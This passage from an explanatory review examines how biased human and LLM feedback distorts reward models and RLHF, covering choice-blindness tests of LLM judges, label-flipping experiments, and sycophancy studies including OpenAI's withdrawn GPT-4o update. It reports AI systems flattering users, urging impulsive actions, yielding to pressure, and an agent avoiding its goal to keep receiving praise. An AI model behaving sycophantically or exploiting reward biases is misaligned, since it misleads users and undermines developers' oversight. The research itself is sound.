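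People gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to make the elf replan. With all three kinds of feedback, those who had read the warning favoured routes further from the edge. The published estimates imply a total shift of about one standard deviation, both on maps that looked grassy and on maps that looked icy.

Shaheen and colleagues also asked people how likely the elf was to slip, and used the answers to estimate how much of the shift came from a changed understanding of the ground. The estimates were 0.59 standard deviations on the grassy maps and 0.33 on the icy ones. The rest of the shift may come from people complying with the text, or from changes in understanding that a single five-point question did not measure. The researchers randomised the text but not people's understanding, so this split is less certain than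 the total effect.

Neither experiment demonstrates a cognitive bias, because the risk of slipping or crashing should affect which route people prefer. The feedback becomes misleading if people's beliefs about the risk are false and the learning algorithm assumes they are accurate. If the ground is actually stable, an algorithm that assumes people know this will infer that they enjoy taking the longer route. Asking for corrections instead of comparisons would not solve the problem, because people's beliefs affected both.

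Dandekar and colleagues used a simulated grid to estimate how much such mistakes lower an agent's score. Random moves made it dangerous for the agent to walk near a cliff. When the agent made no random moves, it earned an average of 7.92 points if the simulated annotator knew this, and 3.49 if the annotator wrongly assumed that 10% of its moves were random. An accurate belief usually gave the best result, but when 10% of the agent's moves really were random, it earned more with an annotator who assumed none were (3.11) than with one who knew the truth (1.47).

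They also derived a limit on the damage in a simplified setting where people make no random errors and the agent follows every preference exactly. If an annotator misjudges the value of one action by δ, the agent's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. At γ = 0.9, the loss could be up to ten times the misjudgement, because the agent may repeat the bad choice whenever it returns to the same situation.

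Neither human experiment used text, so the size of the effect on chatbot data is unknown. But an annotator who believes that a chatbot has checked its sources may, for example, reward a confident citation that she would otherwise distrust. Developers can learn little about this from studies of film ratings, because a viewer can say whether she enjoyed a film without predicting what happens next.

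### Whether LLM judges avoid these problems

An LLM judge doesn't get tired or hurry to finish, and a developer can give it the same guidelines for every pair. Its choice can still depend on things that should not matter, such as which response comes first. Wu tested whether LLM judges would accept a false account of their own choices, as many people did when someone swapped the response they had chosen.

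Wu gave each of fifteen models from eight providers 200 pairs of responses. The model first chose a response from each pair and explained why. In the next message, Wu calmly said that the model had preferred the other response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, but the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time.

These rates aren't comparable with those from the human experiment, because the models' original choice and explanation remained in the conversation, whereas people had to rely on memory.

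Wu therefore ran another version in which the models initially gave only a label. Acceptance of false statements rose significantly in four of the fifteen models. The largest published increase was for DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu writes in the abstract that removing the reasoning makes "blindness" rise from near zero to over 50%, which is true of DeepSeek-R1 but not of most of the models. Six still detected nearly every false statement, and one accepted fewer of them when its explanation was missing. Some models apparently relied on the wording of their earlier explanation to detect the mistake, while others did not need it.

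Social pressure had a much larger effect. Wu correctly stated which response the model had chosen, but called the other one much better and told the model to reconsider. Across thirteen models, the median rate of switching was 91.4%. (Wu excluded two other models because a coding error had combined the pressure with a false statement about their choice.) Switching can be reasonable when two responses are close, but Wu always argued for the response the model had rejected, so a judge that switches this often will endorse almost any choice someone argues for.

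Developers don't normally argue with an LLM judge after it gives a verdict, so the 91.4% isn't an error rate for AI-labelled data. The figure is more relevant when the material being judged contains someone's opinion, such as a user's remark that an answer was excellent or another judge's verdict, though Wu did not test those cases. The fifteen models tested include GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash but none of the strongest models of late 2026, which may behave differently.

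Wu also reports that models accepted false statements more often when their initial preference was weak. But Wu called a preference "strong" if it matched the dataset's human label and "weak" if it didn't, without measuring the model's confidence. When a model with a "weak" preference accepted the false statement, it switched to the response that people had preferred. Some of these switches may have been corrections, made when the model re-evaluated a response it had wrongly rejected.

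Replacing annotators with an LLM judge doesn't necessarily remove their biases either, because the judge may have been trained on people's preferences. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that a judge that has learnt to score comforting responses highly could pass this bias on to a model whose outputs no human annotator has rated. LLM judges are easier to test than people, because a developer can run each trial without the judge having any memory of the last.

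## What biased answers do to a learned reward

How much mistaken answers harm a reward model depends less on their number than on whether they favour the same kind of response. The Bradley–Terry formula with β = 1 shows why.

### Random flips and shared biases

Suppose annotators pick response A over response B 80% of the time. The reward model should then score A 1.39 points higher (ln(0.8/0.2)). If a software fault flips 10% of the labels at random, A keeps 90% of its votes and gains 10% of B's, so its share falls to 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). The gap shrinks to 1.05 points, but A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. Collecting more labels would make that order more certain.

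Random flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones. If 10% of labels are flipped, a 55% preference becomes 54%, which reduces its gap in log-odds by a fifth. A 99% preference becomes 89%, and its gap falls by more than half, from 4.6 to 2.1. A reward model trained on these labels would therefore underestimate how much worse the worst responses are.

A bias that all annotators share can reverse the learned order of two responses. Suppose A is truly 0.5 points better, so 62% of unbiased annotators would pick it, but B is more flattering and every annotator treats the flattery as worth 0.8 points. The gap becomes 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, A's share falls to 43%, and the reward model learns to score B higher. As with the annotators who favoured the left-hand response, extra labels only make the wrong ranking more certain.

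If the 0.8 points came from a habit of favouring one side of the screen, the developer could randomise which side A and B appear on, so the habit would help each half of the time. A would then score higher again, by about 0.43 points instead of 0.5.

Randomising works here because the side of the screen is separate from the text. A typical reward model scores one response at a time without information about where it appeared, so it can't learn to favour the left. But a developer can't randomise which response is more flattering, because flattery is part of the text. The reward model can therefore learn to reward flattery, including on prompts that no annotator has seen.

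### Wu's flipped labels

Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment, also tested how well reward models withstand randomly flipped labels. Wu flipped the labels with software, so this experiment measures the effect of a given share of wrong labels, not how many labels annotators get wrong.

The data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons, which has 160,800 training pairs. Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels and trained two kinds of reward model on the results, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). The main measure was the margin, which is how much higher the reward model scored the chosen response than the rejected one on unaltered test pairs. According to fitted curves, the smaller model's margin halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped, and the larger model's halved at 32.6%.

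These numbers are not safety limits for other reward models. If a reward model exactly matched the probabilities in the flipped data, every reward gap would halve by a flip rate of 25%, and the gaps for strong preferences would halve at lower rates. The larger model's margin stayed above half its original size past 25%, so the halving point must depend on the model and how Wu trained it.

The smaller model's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the chosen response higher, fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%. Wu reasonably treats this as a sign that a standard check misses corruption, but the formula predicts most of this pattern, because accuracy counts only which response scores higher, and random flips shrink the gap between the scores without reversing it.

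With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model ordered 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy barely moved because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% went from wrong to right. Some of these pairs might also have changed if Wu had retrained on the original labels with a different random seed.

Flipping the labels on close calls did more damage than flipping them on clear ones. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the smaller model changed its order on 40% of test pairs, nearly as many as when Wu flipped half of all labels at random (44%). Flipping the 30% with the largest margins changed the order on 23%. Wu considers this worrying because people are more likely to waver on close calls.

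Wu reversed every close preference in the targeted set. Annotators who couldn't decide would get only about half of them wrong, so the experiment resembles a shared bias more than indecision. The result is also surprising when each pair is considered separately, because reversing a 52% preference changes the reward gap by 0.16 points, while reversing a 95% preference changes it by almost six. The damage must therefore come from how the reward model generalises from the reversed pairs, and it may depend on how Wu identified the close ones.

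Wu then had a language model write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, used each reward model to pick the highest-scoring response, and graded the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels. Selecting with a reward model trained on unflipped labels raised the grade by 0.335 points over random selection. This gain shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%.

Even the reward model trained on 50% flipped labels gave its picks higher scores when it had more responses to choose from. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, and it is unavoidable because the highest of 64 random scores will usually exceed the highest of four. A developer therefore can't use a rising reward as evidence that responses are improving. Wu's own grades have a related weakness, because any bias in the original labels counts as quality.

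The original labels already contained errors before Wu flipped any. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, from which Wu infers 10% to 15% noise. That estimate looks low, because if both groups made independent mistakes at the same rate and nothing else caused disagreement, each would have to be wrong about 25% of the time (0.755² + 0.245² ≈ 0.63). Differences of taste may explain part of the disagreement.

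### Separate users and pooled annotators

A recommender system mostly tries to fit each user separately. *A First Look at Selection Bias in Preference Elicitation for Recommendation* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2023) represents users' answers as a table with a row for each user and a column for each topic, such as a genre of music. If one user rates everything too generously, the system can compare each rating with her average. Any remaining bias will mostly affect her own recommendations, although it can also affect those of users with similar tastes.

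Reward model developers usually pool all annotators' choices and give each response one score for all users. Wu points out that this treats annotators as interchangeable, which is why one annotation per pair seems enough. Pooling cancels out opposite tendencies, for example when half of the annotators like bullet points as much as the other half dislike them.

However, a habit can decide the result even if only some annotators have it. In the earlier pair, A is 0.5 points better but flattery adds 0.8 points to B, so B gets the higher score once about 62% of annotators are susceptible to flattery. A system that fitted each person separately would still score A higher for the other 38%, but a pooled reward model applies the majority's bias to them too.

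*Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, notes that annotators can all agree on a judgement and all be mistaken, so high agreement doesn't rule out bias. It also reports that people who train a learning agent with praise and criticism tend to praise much more often than they criticise, and that the agent may then avoid the goal they want it to reach, presumably because reaching it would end the praise. Asking annotators to compare two responses avoids this problem, since they can't approve of both unless the developer allows ties.

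Missing answers can also bias what a system learns. Gupta and colleagues studied what happens when a recommender asks about topics and people answer mostly about those they like. They found no public dataset of such answers, so they simulated one from 15,400 users' ratings of 1,000 songs on Yahoo's music service. Users had chosen which songs to rate, but a separate test set contained ratings of randomly selected songs. They grouped the songs into artificial topics and trained a program to predict each user's rating of each topic. They then repeated the training with a correction that gave more weight to the kinds of ratings people rarely volunteer.

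With 25 topics, the correction reduced the average error from 1.30 to 0.83 rating points. It hardly improved the ranking: the score for the top three topics rose from 0.746 to 0.751, where 1 is perfect. In a second, fully artificial dataset, the correction improved the ranking when selection bias was strongest (from 0.818 to 0.836) but made it slightly worse when selection bias was mild (from 0.761 to 0.751).

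A likely reason is that people rate mostly what they enjoy, so the uncorrected program predicts ratings that are too high for everything. The errors are large but don't change how items are ranked. A constant shift doesn't affect a reward model's rankings either, since only differences between scores matter. But missing answers can distort those rankings when they differ by type of response. If annotators mostly see a chatbot agree with users who are right, they will correctly favour agreement, and the reward model may then also reward agreement when users are wrong.

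### How training enlarges a small gap

A biased reward model affects users once developers train a language model on its scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) calculates how much a gap in scores can change the language model's behaviour. In the idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(k × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Here k measures how strongly training favours high scores, and it is lower when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is stronger.

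Suppose a language model starts by writing A-type and B-type responses equally often, and all responses of the same type get the same score. The table shows the formula's results for the gaps calculated above.

| Score gap in favour of A | Share of A at k = 1 | At k = 5 | At k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (80% preference, accurate labels) | 80% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.05 (same preference, 10% of labels flipped) | 74% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
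| 0.5 (62% preference, no bias) | 62% | 92% | 99% |
| −0.3 (same pair, with the shared bias) | 43% | 18% | 5% |

When training strongly optimizes the learned reward, the random flips barely affect the model's final behavior. The shared bias, however, makes the model write the worse type of response 95% of the time, even though it changed the annotators' choices by only about 20 percentage points. Real training doesn't match this example exactly, because scores vary within each type and training usually stops before reaching the ideal result.

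Shapira and colleagues also show that the effect depends on the starting model. If that model almost never writes B-type responses, training has little to amplify. They prove a similar result for picking the highest-scoring of many responses, where generating more candidates takes the place of raising k.

A learned reward can favour correction even when annotators usually prefer agreement. Suppose a response that agrees with a user's false belief wins 60% of comparisons against each of nine corrections, but only 2% against a tenth, excellent one. It wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the reward scores depend on log-odds, and the one lopsided loss slightly outweighs the nine narrow wins. The corrections score higher on average, so mild training pressure reduces agreement. Developers therefore can't predict from the overall percentage alone whether training will increase or reduce agreement.

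### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for a bias towards confident language, first in people's judgements and then in a trained model. They asked one group of crowdworkers to rate responses from 1 to 5 for overall quality and another group to mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they take effort to find.

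The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They checked a sample of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer.

Assertiveness and overall quality ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Confidence may have raised the ratings, but good responses may also sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. The experiment on factual errors is stronger evidence, because the researchers deliberately varied the tone and compared the crowdworkers' answers with their own checks.

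The evidence is weakest on whether biased ratings affect the trained model. At similar quality ratings, Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B, which was fine-tuned on preference scores by a different method. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. But the models also differed in size, training data and developer, and both had learnt from preferences. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to train the same starting model on two sets of labels, one of them corrected for the errors people miss in confident responses.

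### Length, lists and jargon

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) later compared people with reward models on other features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature while leaving the others roughly unchanged. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs of versions, with three people per pair. The researchers compared the majority choice with those of four reward models and three LLM judges.

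The reward models picked the wordier version 60% of the time and the version with a list 89.5% of the time. People liked lists too, so the models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the list pairs. The choices differed on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and vagueness.

Some of these preferences were visible in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response had a list, that response was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models exaggerate weak patterns in human choices.

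Comparing percentages can overstate this exaggeration. A preference of 54.4% corresponds to a bonus of 0.18 points for jargon. A reward model that has learnt exactly the right bonus will still favour jargon in 100% of pairs that differ only in jargon, because its scores don't vary from day to day as people's judgements do.

The direction of the preferences is better evidence. On the rewritten pairs, people slightly disliked the additions, with an average correlation of −0.12 between a feature and their choices. For a reward model, the average correlation was +0.36. Even an accurately learnt bonus can cause trouble in training, because a language model can gain the 0.18 points by adding jargon on every prompt, including those where annotators would have found it irritating.

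Noise may also make reward models rely more on length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Wu also reports a rise to 0.39 with 50% flipped, but that is a rank correlation, and the figure comparable to the other two is 0.15.

Flipping half of the labels at random left no usable preferences in the data, yet the rank correlation shows that longer responses still tended to score higher. That tendency must have come from the underlying model or the training process. So when a reward model scores longer responses higher, this doesn't prove that its annotators preferred them.

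Neither Wu nor Bharadwaj and colleagues trained a chatbot on these rewards, so their experiments don't show how much longer a chatbot's answers would become.

### Agreement with the user and the GPT-4o update

Researchers have traced the bias towards agreement with the user further into models' behaviour than any other bias. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed comparisons from HH-RLHF in which people judged helpfulness. The researchers described each pair of responses with 23 features and used a statistical model to find which features predicted the choice. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

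Two years later, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model because it was too agreeable. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began removing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

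OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an additional reward signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable responses.

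A small change in the weight of a signal can reverse which answer the reward favors. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction 0.5 points above agreement, while user ratings score agreement 0.8 points above correction. If ratings count half as much as the main signal, correction leads by 0.1 points (0.5 − 0.4). If they count 70% as much, agreement leads by 0.06 points (0.56 − 0.5), and training starts to push the model toward agreement. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

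OpenAI's checks before release had a similar bias. In a small user trial, thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage gave good results. But if users' ratings favour agreeable answers, they will also make an agreeable model look better in a trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update because users had responded well.

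This is the clearest public case of user ratings contributing to a change in a widely used chatbot, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements that separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The company would have to train the same model with and without the ratings to measure their effect.

### How much sycophancy comes from human feedback

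More recent evidence suggests that people do prefer agreement, but only modestly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta examined HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), and Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. They had a language model grade how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On a test sample, its judgements of inappropriate agreement matched human experts' judgements about 93% of the time.

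In many comparisons, the two responses were equally agreeable. In the rest, people chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user made a correct factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter.

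This weakens that explanation, but a modest preference can still have a large effect. If the 59% reflected only agreeableness, it would imply a gap of 0.36 points, more than the 0.3 points that produced a 95% share in the table above. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also warn that a reward model might learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where the user was right.

The datasets differed most when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as a mistaken view of who was to blame in a quarrel. In Arena, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than the rejected response was. The difference was 3 points in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people judge answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a false belief may prefer a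 response that shares it. Arena's result fits this conjecture, since its voters write their own prompts. But the datasets also differ in their topics, instructions and models, so the result doesn't test the conjecture.

Shapira and colleagues measured the effect on public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken suggestion, and generated 64 responses that accepted the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave the responses that accepted the mistake a higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of many responses increased agreement with the mistake on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

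A reward can favour agreement even without human annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, with LLM judges whose grading instructions either emphasised or suppressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. Emphasising these values rather than suppressing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others.

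Much of a model's sycophancy may also exist before preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training: learning to continue text, fine-tuning on example answers, and preference training. It measured whether the models abandoned correct answers when challenged, echoed the user's opinions, and protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

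Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and measure, reduced it in four and left it unchanged in one. The increases averaged 4.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on example answers often increased sycophancy much more. For example, the advice score of OLMo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 53% to 84% during fine-tuning and then to 88% after preference training.

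These results are a good reason not to attribute all sycophancy to RLHF, but they don't rule out human judgements as a cause. Preference training can use verdicts from LLM judges, so its effect in these models needn't match the effect of human comparisons. The models also differ from GPT-4o, where OpenAI added ratings from users. And the example answers used in fine-tuning can come from existing models, as OpenAI notes of its own training. If annotators' preferences had made those earlier models more agreeable, the new model could learn the same behaviour before it was trained on any comparisons. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to trace where the example answers came from, then fine-tune the same starting model on answers written by models with and without preference training.

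## Preventing bias when asking and correcting for it afterwards

A developer who suspects that a number on the screen shifts people's answers can remove the number, or leave it and subtract its estimated effect later. Correction also works on answers that people have already given, but the developer has to know how far the number moved each answer.

### Subtracting an anchor or hiding it

Adomavicius and colleagues tried both prevention and correction in *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014). They wrote an algorithm to adjust ratings they knew anchoring had distorted, and ran laboratory experiments on interfaces meant to reduce anchoring while people gave their ratings. They found the algorithm "very problematic", most likely because anchoring affects different users and items very differently. Some interfaces reduced the bias more than others, so the researchers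 favour preventing it when people give their ratings.

Their experiment with jokes, in which ratings moved by an average of 0.35 stars per star of distortion, helps explain the algorithm's trouble. Suppose one woman ignores the displayed number, another shifts her rating by 0.7 stars per star of distortion, and both see a prediction that is one star too high. Their ratings are wrong by 0 and 0.7 stars. If the developer subtracts the average effect from both, the errors become −0.35 and +0.35. The group's average is now right, but the typical individual error is as large as before, and the woman who ignored the number now has a wrong rating. This matters because a recommender has to choose films for each woman separately.

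The developer could try to correct each person's ratings for how much the number shown influences her. In the earlier feedback example, a woman saw 4.43 and reported 3.43. Her own opinion was 3.43 if she gave the number no weight, 3 if she gave it 30% of the weight ((3.43 − 0.3 × 4.43)/0.7 = 3), and 2.43 if she gave it half. The developer can't tell from this rating alone which weight is right. The developer could estimate the weight by randomly raising and lowering the predictions shown to her over many films, but that would mean showing her wrong predictions. With a 30% weight, the correction also makes any noise in her ratings 43% larger, because it divides by 0.7.

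In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani state assumptions under which a program can recover people's own preferences from a single snapshot of a recommender's ratings, without knowing when anyone gave them. They tested their method on synthetic and real data, but researchers can check the recovered preferences against the true ones only in the synthetic data and have to rely on the assumptions for real users.

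Adomavicius and colleagues also softened their view somewhat in *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution*, writing that some later corrections show promise. One of these corrections assumes that people move towards earlier ratings that are close to an item's quality and away from ratings that are far from it. It made rating predictions somewhat more accurate, but Adomavicius and colleagues still wanted experiments to check whether people behave this way. If the ratings used to test the predictions are also anchored, greater accuracy is only weak evidence that the correction works.

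Most attempts to prevent bias have only reduced it. *Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) compared seven ways of displaying a predicted rating. Graphical displays produced less bias than numerical ones, but none of the seven eliminated it. The bias was stronger when the prediction used the same scale as the user's answer.

But changing the scale is not enough to prevent bias. *Recommender Systems, Ground Truth, and Preference Pollution* describes an experiment in which people saw a song's predicted rating in stars and named the price they would pay in cents. Raising the prediction by one star raised that price by almost 20%, even when people had to listen to a sample first. Leaving out the rating worked better. Lists of top recommendations produced no discernible bias unless they included ratings.

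Predictions help people decide what to watch, so a film site becomes less useful if it hides them. Adomavicius and colleagues leave open whether a prediction can be useful before the film without influencing the rating afterwards. The decision is easier for an AI developer because annotators don't need predictions to choose which responses to judge. The developer can withhold suggested labels and reward-model scores until the annotator has answered, just as a group program can delay showing other people's votes.

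### Teaching people to answer as the formula assumes

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed how people answered, rather than changing the data or the distractions. They taught participants how to score a delivery game in which a vehicle drives across a grid, then asked them to compare pairs of short routes. In one version of the scoring, each move subtracts a point, each coin adds one, and reaching the destination adds 50.

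There are at least two sensible ways to compare routes. One is partial return, the points scored along a route, and the other is regret, how far the route's decisions fall short of the best ones. Suppose each move loses one point, a coin earns one, and reaching the destination earns 50. Routes A and B both have three moves. A picks up a coin but ends ten moves from the destination, while B picks up nothing and ends four moves away. A has the higher partial return, −2 against −3. But if the vehicle then drives straight to the destination, A finishes with 38 points and B with 43, so B reflects better decisions and has lower regret. An algorithm that assumes people compare partial return will learn the wrong scores if they compare regret.

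Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people towards one standard or the other in three ways:

- They displayed each route's points or regret next to it. This requires knowing the true scoring, so it only tests whether people can be influenced at all.
- They trained people to calculate points or regret and to choose accordingly.
- They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

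The table shows whether people's choices fitted the intended standard significantly better than those of a control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards points | Towards good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the calculation | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then choices in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then choices in a different game | 10 | Yes | No |
| New question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No |

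Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game exhausted people. Participants trained on regret reported more trouble focusing than those trained to add up points. Untrained people already judged by decisions more than by points, which also left less room for improvement.

Answers that fit the formula better did not always produce a better reward. People trained to add up points did so reliably, yet the algorithm learned comparatively poor rewards from their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the points formula, which can leave the right reward undetermined. Training people on regret did not significantly change their choices in the second game, but the rewards learned from those choices more often led to near-perfect driving. Each group had ten people, so this could be luck.

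Rewording a question can also have unintended effects. In another version of the game, tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, so a good decision could end badly. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider both the points scored and where the vehicle ended up. The wording did not significantly shift people's choices in that direction, but it did significantly shift them towards choices based on the quality of decisions.

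### Clarifying a question or supplying the answer

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they don't seek to change what people want, only how they express it. That claim is safe for this game because the researchers set the value of a coin and participants had no preferences of their own to change. The experiments can't show whether similar training would change an annotator's views on honesty or tact.

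A new question clarifies a preference if it makes clear what the developer wants to know and he uses the answer for that purpose. An annotator may think response A is more accurate and still say she would rather receive B. If the developer asks which response is more accurate and then reports that people prefer A, he misuses her answer. Neither of her answers is a mistake, so he could collect both. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest something similar with a lottery. Winning is better than losing, but buying a ticket is a poor decision, and an algorithm can learn more from both judgements than from either one.

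Training steers annotators when it tells them which response is better. As with the moderation rules discussed earlier, this is fine if the developer is open about wanting a certain kind of response, such as a sympathetic one, and doesn't present the annotators' choices as evidence of what people like. To see how much the training affects, the developer could also ask trained and untrained annotators which response they would rather receive themselves. If the two groups answer differently, the training has changed more than how they apply the guidelines.

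For now, the specific interventions have limited use in chatbot training, where people usually judge single responses and the formulas for points and regret give similar results. They could matter more for AI agents that carry out tasks over many steps. An annotator must then decide whether to reward a lucky outcome or a sensible plan, and if the question is vague, the developer can't tell which one she rewarded.

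### Giving suspect labels less weight

Often the labels already exist and nobody can ask the annotators again. For this case, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, keep all the labels but reduce the influence of those that look biased. One of their examples is the Linda problem, a question about a fictional woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

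The method has four steps:

1. An LLM judge receives the question, both answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice.
2. A formula converts D into a separate rationality parameter for that label: β = logistic(k(θ − D)), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). At D = θ, β is 0.5, and k determines how sharply β falls as D rises past that point.
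3. The developer trains a reward model on all the labels, using each label's own β.
4. The developer trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose k is 10 and θ is 0.5. A label with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02. Three annotators choose the feminist bank teller, with D = 0.9, and a fourth chooses the bank teller, with D = 0.1. If the reward model starts by scoring both answers equally, each label raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the other in proportion to the label's β. The β values of the three mistaken labels add up to about 0.05, while the correct label has a β of 0.98, so the correct answer gets the higher score even though only one of the four annotators chose it.

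Using the same β for every label can't achieve this, because it changes the size of the gap between two scores but not which score is higher. The judge also has to assess the chosen answer as well as the question. If it marked down every label on a tricky question, an annotator who wasn't misled would lose as much influence as those who were.

Horter and colleagues tested the method mainly on CogBias, a set of about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases. They left out stereotyping because they consider it a social bias. Simulated annotators labelled the pairs, and in the main version they chose the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Mistral 7B, a small open language model, gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training and 67.6% of the time after training with adjusted values of β.

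| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers with β fixed at 1 | With adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β and random values did about as badly as β = 1 in the main version. The adjusted method also raised the score of a second model, Qwen3 8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell by a non-significant 0.5 percentage points. On a second dataset with only 21 test questions, the method clearly beat fixed β, but its 8.3-point lead over the untrained model could be due to chance.

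The task gets harder as the number of biased labels grows, and the formula suggests this is because one correct label has to outweigh them all. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, the correct label outweighs three biased ones if the judge gives at least a 61% probability that the biased answer is the more biased of the two. It outweighs five if the judge gives at least 66%.

### What the judge has to know

The results behind the 67.6% average differed greatly between types of bias. The method beat fixed β by more than 80 percentage points on the 21 types that the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy. It gained at most one point on the four types where the judge's accuracy was below 55%, which is close to guessing.

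Poor judging caused no further decline relative to fixed β, which Horter and colleagues find reassuring, but fixed β scored about 2% overall. If it did similarly badly on those four types, so did the adjusted model, which would put it far below the untrained model's average of 42.4%. A developer who suspected such a bias and had no competent judge for it would probably do better to leave those labels out.

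The paper also tests how well the method tolerates errors by adding noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy falls from 83% to 57%. The average adjustment remained larger on pairs the judge got right than on pairs it got wrong, but the ratio between them fell from 1.84 to 1.12. Because the test only recalculated the weights, it doesn't show how a model trained with them would perform. Where biased labels outnumber correct ones three to one, giving the correct labels slightly more weight isn't enough to outweigh the biased ones.

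The method also needs some known answers. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types for which the CogBias judge's scores tended to point in the wrong direction, and reversed the scores for those types. They also chose the values of k and θ that best separated correct labels from biased ones. A developer can prepare such examples for probability puzzles, but not for a request for a funny poem, which has no correct answer.

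Even with a good judge, it is unclear how much the human labels contribute. If the judge identified every biased answer and gave those labels no weight, the reward model would learn only from labels that agreed with the judge. Comparing it with a reward model trained directly on the judge's verdicts would show whether the annotators added anything.

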